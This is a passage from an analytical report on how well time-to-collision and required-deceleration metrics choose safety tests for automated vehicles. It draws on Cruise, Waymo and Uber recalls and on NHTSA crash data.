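Neither TTC nor required deceleration has a usable value while a car is dragging someone, for the reasons given under "What the formulas cannot register". A severity score based on speed would be lower for the dragging than for the impact, because the car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and then dragged her at no more than 7.7 mph. Yet Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse.

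A test that ended at first contact could not have shown the car moving off, but it could have exposed the error that led to this, because the software classified the impact as soon as it happened. A tester would have seen the mistake by comparing that classification with the simulator's record of where the person was. Counting collisions alone would not have revealed it. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes pre-release tests that compare simulated collisions by Waymo's system with those of a reference driver model. Such a comparison shows whether a car avoids people, but not what it does after hitting one.

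The high score of the first contact would have been only partly useful for choosing a test, because TTC and required deceleration are the same whether a person steps out 6.55 m ahead of a car doing 18.4 mph or lands there face down. A developer choosing tests by score would have had no reason to prefer the person on the ground. But according to Cruise, the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. The lidar would have detected much more of a standing pedestrian, so the car might well have recognised a frontal impact and stayed where it was.

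Criticality metrics can provide starting points for testing what a car does after a collision. A search for low time to collision (TTC) produces many simulated collisions, and a developer could let each one that involves a person run for another ten seconds. The simulation would have to keep the person in the scene and allow them to end up under the car, and the developer would vary the person's posture and position. A suitable score is the distance the car travels after contact before it has confirmed that the person is clear.

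*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a learned planner tested in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that lets a run continue after a crash. The planner had been trained only on successful drives, so it had no examples of what to do after a collision. In many cases it kept accelerating and often hit something else. This behaviour came from a gap in the training data, whereas Cruise's car was following a hand-written rule. Either kind of fault can show up if the test continues for long enough after the first collision.

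However, the outcome score has to penalise driving on after a crash. In CARLA, a car that keeps driving may get clear of the crash and complete more of its route, which can raise its total score even after penalties for the extra collisions. A car that waits at the scene may be penalised as blocked, which can end the run.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, had a similar problem in May 2025, when a person on an electric scooter ran into one of its stationary robotaxis and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. While it stood still, neither TTC nor required deceleration would have shown any danger. Zoox said that in rare cases its vehicles might resume travel without continuing to detect a person nearby (Carrier Management, 2025). It recalled the software, and reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that it had identified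 the cause, written an update and tested it in simulation and on vehicles within a week.

Besides improving their tests, developers can restrict when a car moves after a crash. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a person should not move again without approval from a human, or at least a very fast response from a remote operator. That rule would have prevented the dragging no matter where the software estimated the pedestrian to be, and a developer could have arrived at it by asking in advance when pulling over might do harm. However, more cars would stand in traffic after minor bumps while they wait for a response.

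### How often it would happen again

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023, under recall number 23E-086. The update changed how the software detects and responds to collisions, and Cruise said it would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

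Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. If such a collision happens once per 10 million miles on average, the chance of at least one in that distance is 39%, and if it happens once per 100 million, the chance is 5%. To have a 95% chance of encountering the fault on the road, Cruise would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles, depending on the rate, or 6 to 60 times as far as it had.

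The estimate is uncertain, and Cruise has not published the calculation behind it. The road record alone could not have narrowed the estimate down, because one event in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

Near misses can reveal a lot about how well a car avoids people, but not what it does after hitting one. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, closed its investigation, it had data on 1,113 Cruise reports of conflicts with pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts only five collisions among them, three of which caused injuries. The car took avoiding action in all five.

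Cruise reached its estimate after about three weeks of searching old driving data and simulating comparable circumstances, which was much faster than driving. By then, however, it knew that the test had to include a person on the ground and continue after the car hit them.

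## Recalls and investigations of collisions that ordinary braking would have avoided

The dragging crash of October 2023 depended on an unusual chain of events, but other robotaxi faults came to light in much simpler situations, when a car hit a pole, a chain or the back of a bus. In these cases, the car could probably have stopped in time without braking hard. They are the most direct evidence from the road that automated systems can fail where criticality metrics show little danger.

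Most of this evidence comes from the reports that manufacturers file with NHTSA when they recall a product. A robotaxi company usually recalls software and installs the replacement itself, so the number of vehicles in a report is the number that ran the software, not the number that failed. The reports describe the defect and the events that led to the recall, but they seldom give speeds or distances. As a rough guide, a car braking at 3 m/s², the limit for a kinematically benign situation, stops within 3.3 m from 10 mph, 21 m from 25 mph and 67 m from 45 mph.

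### A utility pole, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen when four things were true at once:

- The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
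- The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
- The object was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over beside it.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Time-to-collision (TTC) and required deceleration do not include one. A simple check that treated the pole like any other obstacle would have called for braking, but the car's software seems to have discounted the pole.

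Waymo gives no figure for the speed, but a car doing 10 mph needs only 3.3 m to stop gently, so the scene was very probably benign unless something hid the pole. A tester who selected scenes by required deceleration would have skipped it. TTC might have flagged it, but along with many harmless scenes, because TTC often drops below 1.5 s in careful parking.

The fourth condition conflicts with how developers usually choose tests. A second object near the pole would have made the collision less likely, because the car would have steered away from that object. Ponn and colleagues filtered highway scenes to keep only those where another vehicle forces a reaction. A city version of that filter would have excluded the alley scene.

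Eight days before the car hit the pole, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo's cars. Seventeen were crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and none had a reported injury. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company's cars hit chains, gates or similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. NHTSA had cited seven of these collisions, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine.

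Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It says the software it released in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December, about two weeks before the company finished installing that release across its fleet.

Gentle braking would probably have prevented most of these collisions, but the filing doesn't prove this for any of them. A closed steel gate is visible from far away, but a chain is thin, so the sensors may detect it only at short range. A car travelling at 15 mph would have to detect the chain from at least 7.5 m away to stop with gentle braking. NHTSA also describes some of the objects as "semi-stationary", and a gate that swings shut in front of a moving car could require hard braking.

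Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, which covers almost every possible fault. If the software failed to detect a chain, a learned component was probably responsible, but if it detected the chain and the car kept going, the cause could equally be a hand-written rule.

Before 2018, an Uber test car had a similar accident when it struck a bent bollard leaning out of a bicycle lane into its path, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

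Any test with a chain across the road, hard or easy, would expose a detector that never recognises chains. But someone has to think of including a chain, and they are unlikely to get the idea from recordings of human near misses.

### Vehicles whose movements the software misjudged

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The car and the tow truck both kept moving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go.

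Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* covers software older than the 20 December 2023 release. According to NHTSA, every affected car had the update by 12 January 2024.

Following a slow vehicle usually scores as safe. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 15 m behind a tow truck travelling at 8 m/s. The TTC is 7.5 s and the required deceleration is 0.13 m/s², so neither metric would select the scene. The real gaps may have been smaller, but Waymo's explanation doesn't suggest that the pickup moved suddenly.

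Two collisions with the same pickup within minutes suggest a fault that occurs nearly every time the software encounters such a vehicle. If the fault caused a collision in only one of every 1,000 such encounters, the chance of two collisions in two encounters would be one in a million. Near misses give little warning of a fault that either causes a collision or has no effect.

Cruise also had a prediction failure in March 2023, when one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. The bus then slowed down, but the software predicted its motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward and would pull the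 rear section with it, so the car began to brake too late.

The faulty software dated from 12 January, and Cruise replaced it two days after the collision. Cruise attributes no other collision to the fault. The company voluntarily filed the recall, which covered its 300 driving systems.

Cruise gives no speeds in the filing. In a hypothetical case with both vehicles at 5 m/s and the bus braking at 1.5 m/s², TTC is infinite at first and the required deceleration is 1.5 m/s². But Cruise says the fault could occur when the bus slowed while close to the car, so the real stop may have required harder braking.

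Criticality metrics work well when one vehicle follows another, and developers routinely test braking by the vehicle ahead. Such tests would have exposed Cruise's fault only if they included an articulated bus whose front section had disappeared from view a few seconds earlier. A metric computed from a single instant gives the same score whether the front section has just disappeared or was never visible.

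Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over another case involving a blocked view. A car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The published account doesn't include the car's speed or what it hit, so it doesn't show whether gentle braking would have helped.

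### The fatal Uber crash in Tempe

The only fatal crash among these cases also has the fullest public record. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator at the wheel hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk.

The car's radar first detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was doing 44.3 mph, or 19.8 m/s. NTSB puts the car 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact at 3.9 s. It had covered another 34 m since first detecting her, judging by its recorded speeds, so the required deceleration at first detection was

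19.8² / (2 × 108) = 1.8 m/s²

The time to collision (TTC) was about 5.5 s, assuming the pedestrian kept walking at the same pace. If a tester counts only objects already in the car's lane, the TTC was infinite. Either way, neither metric would have picked out the scene at that point.

The next table shows how the software interpreted her as the car approached, and the braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, calculated from the car's recorded speeds.

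| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | About 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | About 7 m/s² |
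| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Over 8 m/s² |

The software tracked the pedestrian until impact but never labelled her as one. Each time it changed her label, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

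Braking at 3 m/s² would have prevented the collision if it had started by about 3.5 s before impact. The software had been tracking the pedestrian for two seconds by then. It predicted a collision only 1.2 s before impact, when stopping in time required more than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms. It was not designed to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe.

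That one-second wait probably mattered less than the earlier errors. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car that started braking at 1.2 s would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39 mph.

When the car first detected her, ordinary braking would have avoided the collision, but the car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

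The crash had causes other than machine learning. The changing labels may well have come from a learned classifier, but discarding the tracking history and suppressing the brakes were design decisions. NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its operators.

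Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told the NTSB the revised version would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Stopping from that point would have required braking at about 2.6 m/s².

Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash without leading the company to fix the fault. A test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would probably have led to a fix, as would a more critical version in which she stepped out later. Li, Sifakis and colleagues would also have kept the original scene in their test set, because a car that held its speed would hit the pedestrian.

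### Hazards with nothing in the way

Some recalls concern dangerous driving where there was nothing for the car to hit. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the buses had withdrawn their stop arms. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), no collisions resulted, but the company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour.

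Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such failures until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car would start moving. This filing links a failure to a change in prediction more clearly than any other, although Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was learned.

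When a car waiting for a stopped school bus sets off along an empty lane, TTC and required deceleration both indicate no danger, even though a child may step out from in front of the bus. A developer who chose tests by either score would have had little reason to include this scene when checking the August release. Checking that the car does not move while the stop arm is out would have caught the fault in any test that included a stopped school bus.

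In November 2025, Waymo installed an update meant to stop its cars from passing school buses. NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, Claims Journal reported.

In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

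A car can stop gently from 40 mph in 53 m, so braking would have been easy if the water was visible from that distance. Neither time to collision (TTC) nor required deceleration would normally reflect the hazard, because water is not a road user and tools rarely list it as an obstacle. The system detected the water but made the wrong decision about how to respond.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in six events. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo filed the report on 17 June and amended it on 2 July.

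Criticality metrics could make this fault worse if a developer relied on them to judge a planner. A closed lane is often empty, so a car that moves into it from heavy traffic has a longer TTC than one that stays in the open lane. The score improves until a worker or a parked lorry appears ahead, and by then the car may be approaching at freeway speed. Stopping gently from 65 mph takes about 140 m.

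By 29 June, every driverless Waymo car had software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In one of the incidents behind the ban, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In another, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic and, according to Rivers, briefly drove on the shoulder.

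Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

### What the recalls can and cannot establish

Of these cases, only the Tempe crash has a public record detailed enough to calculate the braking needed. The argument that the pole and barrier scenes were benign relies on low speed or on objects that stood still in view of the sensors. For the bus, it relies on Cruise's admission that its car began to brake too late.

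The filings also give little evidence of whether learned components were at fault. In all seven of their filings on these cases, Waymo and Cruise left the field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported". Their defect descriptions mention functions such as perception and prediction, but not the kind of software that performed them. Both companies used learned models for such work, so a fault in a learned model is plausible in the pole, pickup, bus and school-bus cases. But an incomplete map contributed to the pole collision, and a rule about priority vehicles contributed to the school-bus violations.

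Recalls are also a selected sample, and companies file them after different numbers of collisions. Cruise filed one after a single collision with a bus. Waymo recalled its software over collisions with chains and gates only after there had been 16, although it had updated the software months before the recall.

Recalls and investigations probably over-represent benign situations. If a van cuts in 10 m ahead of a robotaxi and the two collide, investigators may well blame the van's driver, but if a robotaxi hits a pole, there is no other driver to blame. In 2024, NHTSA deliberately looked at crashes in which Waymo's car was the only vehicle being driven, along with possible traffic violations, so its list could not have shown how Waymo's cars handled dangerous moves by other drivers.

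Testing before release may bias the sample in the same direction. If developers concentrate on critical scenarios and fix the faults they find there, the faults that remain after release will tend to appear in calmer scenes. A high share of recalls for collisions with poles and chains could therefore be partly a sign that criticality-based testing works.

Some investigations may involve more critical situations. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and NTSB are examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. If the child came into view only at the last moment, the car might have had too little room to brake gently, even with a perfect detector.

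The table lists the cases by date, with a judgement of how each would have scored before the car went wrong.

| Case | Speed | Stated cause | Likely selection score | Learned component at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian with bicycle, March 2018 | 44 mph | Mainly an inattentive operator; the software also failed to predict her path | Benign: TTC 5.5 s, 1.8 m/s² | Possibly the classifier, but design rules also contributed |
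| Waymo, chains and gates, December 2022 to December 2024 | Unknown | Detection or response | Benign if the sensors could register the barrier in time | Unclear |
| Cruise, articulated bus, March 2023 | Unknown | Wrong prediction after the front section went out of view | Mild at first, depending on the gap | Plausible |
| Waymo, towed pickup, December 2023 | Unknown; both vehicles moving | Wrong prediction because of the pickup's orientation | Probably benign | Plausible |
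| Waymo, utility pole, May 2024 | Low | Low damage score and no hard road edge on the map | Benign by required deceleration; TTC might flag it | Plausible for the damage score |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Stopped or slowing | New prediction method combined with a rule about priority vehicles | No danger | Plausible for the prediction |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Reduced, on a 40 mph road | Car slowed but did not stop | No road user to score | Detection worked; unclear for the response |
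| Waymo, construction zones, April and May 2026 | Freeway driving | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | No danger while the lane is empty | Unclear |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Freeway driving | Car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it | No danger while the lane is empty | Unclear |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic, recall of November 2026 | Unknown | Something temporarily hid the officer | Unknown | Unclear |

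## How often such failures occur and how much harm they do

Recalls show what kinds of fault reach the road, but not how common they are or how many people they hurt. For that, researchers rely on the crash reports that companies have had to send to NHTSA since 2021 under its Standing General Order.

### What companies have to report

A company must report a crash on a public road if its ADS was engaged at impact or in the 30 seconds before. The report is due within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is hit. Reports of lesser crashes are due monthly.

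Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact that caused damage. They now have to report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one in the crash, or it was the striking vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the aim was to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. Minor collisions with poles and gates still qualify, so their share of all reports should rise after June 2025 even if the cars drive as before.

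*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) counts 137 data fields in the files up to July 2024. These include the automated vehicle's speed before the crash, its movement, the speed limit and the damaged areas, but not time-to-collision (TTC), required deceleration or the distance at which the car first sensed what it hit.

The companies write the crash accounts, and their wording can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read these accounts and decide which vehicle struck the other, based only on where they touched. The model agreed with the damage fields in only seven of the 26 crashes where those fields showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, so Jang used the damage fields for that question.

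Companies also fill in the forms differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who takes "none" to mean driverless would count 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) complained in a letter to NHTSA of duplicate records and fully redacted accounts. It also found that "minor damage" sometimes meant a scratched bumper and sometimes seemed to mean a broken rear windscreen. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them.

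### Who hits whom, and at what speed

The most careful public count is in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who read the incident accounts themselves. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, events off public roads, events that were not crashes, and crashes under manual driving, which left 736. They then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police, counting the doubtful ones as reportable.

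| Speed of the automated vehicle | Crashes | Share of all crashes | Police-reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 429 | 58% | 61 (14%) |
| 1 to 10 mph | 184 | 25% | 45 (24%) |
| 11 to 24 mph | 82 | 11% | 35 (43%) |
| 25 mph or more | 39 | 5% | 18 (46%) |
| Unknown | 2 | Under 1% | 0 |

In more than four out of five crashes, the automated vehicle was traveling at 10 mph or less. A stationary robotaxi hit by another car at 40 mph also belongs in the top row, so not all of these were low-speed impacts.

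Only nine of the 736 crashes (1.2%) were collisions with fixed objects. In a larger set that runs to August 2026, Jang found 59 such collisions among 2,653 incidents (2.2%). Neither analysis has a separate category for parked vehicles, so a robotaxi that scrapes a parked car would probably count as a sideswipe.

The count of nine fixed-object crashes must omit at least seven collisions, because Waymo alone hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times in the last two years of the same period. The IIHS researchers excluded private driveways and car parks, where many gates and chains stand, and did not count contact with a parking gate's arm as a crash. Restricting the count to public roads suits a comparison with police records, but it removes some of the clearest examples of a car driving into something it had room to stop for.

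The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 of the 736 crashes, and in 22 of the 159 that were police-reportable. Ten of those 22 were T-bone or angle crashes, which typically happen where paths cross. Three were front-to-rear crashes, two involved fixed objects, two involved pedestrians and one involved a cyclist. So failing to stop for something in the way can explain at most about one in seven of the reportable crashes on public roads, and many of those happened in the kind of traffic criticality-based tests concentrate on. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, coded 1,493 crashes up to June 2025 for NHTSA, and Teoh and colleagues describe that paper's findings on crash types as consistent with their own.

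That limit leaves out cars that brake for no good reason. If an automated vehicle brakes because its detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the driver behind runs into it, it counts as the struck vehicle. The IIHS researchers thought the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to seven of 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes, although it was the striking vehicle in only three. It may therefore have been the main contributor to at least four crashes in which it did not hit the vehicle ahead.

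Jang looked for a sign of this problem across all companies and didn't find one. Automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes and human-driven ones in 65%, so the figures don't show unusual stopping. The check is weak, though, because a car that brakes sharply may still be rolling when the car behind hits it.

### The missing seconds before the crash

None of these counts shows whether a hazard looked benign before the system acted. Suppose a robotaxi runs into a stationary car at 20 mph. If the car was in clear view from 100 m, the required deceleration at that point was 0.4 m/s². If a lorry ahead swerved and revealed the car at 5 m, it was 8 m/s². The two crashes could produce identical crash reports, but a developer who chose tests by required deceleration would have skipped the first scene and tested the second.

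The type of crash is only a rough guide to whether the car had time to react. A car that hits a fixed object such as a pole usually had time, but a car that hits a gate may not have, because the gate can swing shut in front of it. Front-to-rear crashes include both cars that fail to detect a stationary queue and cars that hit a vehicle that suddenly cut in.

A company could answer the question by also publishing, for each crash, how far away the hazard was when it came within view of the sensors and how fast the car was moving at that moment. Exponent had recordings of this kind for the Cruise dragging crash. NHTSA does not plan to collect such detail. It kept the reporting requirements unchanged in 2026 and observed that making companies report near misses would add to their burden, so outsiders cannot use this database to extrapolate from near misses either.

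### Waymo's injuries by type of crash

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a full comparison with human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and adjusting for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was to blame.

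| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Secondary, following an earlier crash | 23 | 55 | −59% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 12 | 68 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
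| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |

Nearly half of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind. The IIHS study found 13 reportable two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and two in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead.

The two single-vehicle crashes are the closest match to the pole and gate collisions. Two events in 271 million miles give a 95% confidence interval from one per 38 million miles to one per 1.1 billion. The 97% reduction is weak evidence of reliable detection, because human drivers often leave the road when they are drunk, tired or speeding. An automated car could avoid nearly all of those crashes and still fail to detect chains.

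Injury counts also understate the danger because many robotaxis travel empty. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied robotaxi and 14% of those with an empty one. The effect should be strongest in single-vehicle crashes, where there is usually nobody else to injure. If half of Waymo's cars were empty when they hit something, two injury crashes might have been about four if every car had carried passengers.

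The IIHS study, the source of the overall crash rates quoted at the start, is independent of Waymo and supports the general pattern with a smaller sample. It compared 64 reportable crashes in 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than the human rate, and its single-vehicle crash rate was 85% lower. Waymo had only one crash with a fixed object, which is too few to rule out a rate equal to the human one.

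Cyclists are the exception. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but in Waymo's own figures its rate of injury crashes with them was 86% lower. The IIHS result is based on only three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, IIHS left out robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, while Waymo raised the human figures. Waymo's result deserves more weight because its sample is larger, though the company produced it.

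Jang compared the mix of crash types across all companies from 2021 to 2024, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. A smaller share does not by itself prove a lower rate, but it is consistent with the other two comparisons.

Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS one covers freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data. This omission matters because a car that enters a closed freeway lane may be travelling at over 60 mph. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, have since worked out the first human freeway benchmarks for such comparisons.

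### The case for testing where the injuries are

A defender of criticality metrics can accept everything in the recalls and still argue that developers are right to focus their limited tests on fast conflicts with other road users, because those cause most injuries. On this view, hitting a chain in a driveway is embarrassing but less likely to hurt anyone.

Joksch's model of crash severity supports this view. In the model, the chance of a death rises with the fourth power of the change in speed, so a collision with a 30 mph change is 81 times as likely to kill as one with a 10 mph change. A developer could therefore accept dozens more of the 10 mph collisions for each 30 mph collision prevented and still reduce deaths.

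The crash counts also support concentrating on crossing traffic, which is the largest source of harm. Over the distance Waymo's cars drove, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, about 39% of their total, while Waymo had 15. Human drivers would also have had 241 crashes there severe enough to open an airbag, more than half of all their airbag crashes, while Waymo had 12. Single-vehicle crashes made up about 1% of Waymo's injury crashes, and NHTSA's original list of collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles included no reported injuries.

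Waymo has also tested its system in simulated reconstructions of real fatal collisions. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) had the system face the driver who had created the danger. In every event in these company-run simulations, the system reduced the risk of serious injury more than a model of an unimpaired human who kept their eyes on the conflict.

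### High speed and high criticality are different things

Criticality scores often don't identify the crashes that would do the most harm, although the argument depends on their doing so. A score computed beforehand measures how hard a crash is to avoid, but the harm depends on how fast the car is going if it crashes.

A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary trailer in clear view 200 m ahead has a TTC of 6.7 s and a required deceleration of 2.25 m/s², so the scene is low-risk by both metrics. If the detector never recognises the trailer, the car hits it at 30 m/s (67 mph). A car travelling at 15 m/s when an obstacle appears 15 m ahead has a TTC of 1 s and a required deceleration of 7.5 m/s², so any filter would keep the scene. If the system responds at once and brakes at 7 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s (9 mph).

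The Tempe crash followed the first pattern, with a mild score at first detection and an impact at 39 mph. A developer who wants the choice of tests to reflect injuries could rank scenes by the speed at which the car would crash if the system did nothing. That ranking puts the trailer scene at the top. It would also select much ordinary driving, because a car that does nothing soon hits something in almost any traffic. The developer would still need another way to choose among those scenes.

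Severity also depends on who gets hit. Joksch's model describes collisions between vehicles, and a pedestrian has no vehicle structure to absorb the impact. Cruise's car never exceeded 7.7 mph while it dragged the woman. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. It rightly excludes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists from that figure, because a small change in the car's speed indicates little about how badly they were hurt.

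The data include too few serious injuries to show how much slow crashes contribute. Of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study, six involved a serious injury and none was fatal, so a single case like the Cruise dragging would be a sixth of the serious-injury crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles. RCCADS (2026), a research consortium on occupant protection, counted six serious or fatal cases among 800 incidents reported in a year. Teoh and colleagues tabulate speeds and injuries separately, and Waymo sorts its injury crashes by type, so neither source shows how many injuries occurred in slow collisions and how many in fast ones.

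### One fault in every car

Low-speed collisions may matter more as a warning than for the damage they do. Suppose a detector fails on some kind of stationary object, and 99 of every 100 resulting collisions happen at 10 mph and one at 40 mph. By Joksch's model, the 40 mph collision is 256 times as likely to be fatal as each 10 mph collision. It would account for 72% of the expected deaths from the fault, although a developer reading the first few dozen reports would probably see only minor damage.

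Some faults can't easily recur at high speed. Waymo's pole collision required a pole inside the roadway and no hard road edge on the map, a combination that is common in alleys and rare on fast roads. A fault in recognising a type of vehicle isn't limited to slow roads in this way. To tell which kind of fault caused a slow collision, a developer can repeat the collision in simulation at higher speeds, which takes little effort once the fault is known.

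Every car in a fleet normally runs the same software, so the harm from a fault grows with the fleet. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. If all 16 barrier collisions happened in driverless operation, that is about one every 3 million miles, or a quarter of the rate of all its police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study. Waymo now drives 50 million miles every three months, so if the fault were still in place, it would have about 16 such collisions in that time rather than in two years.

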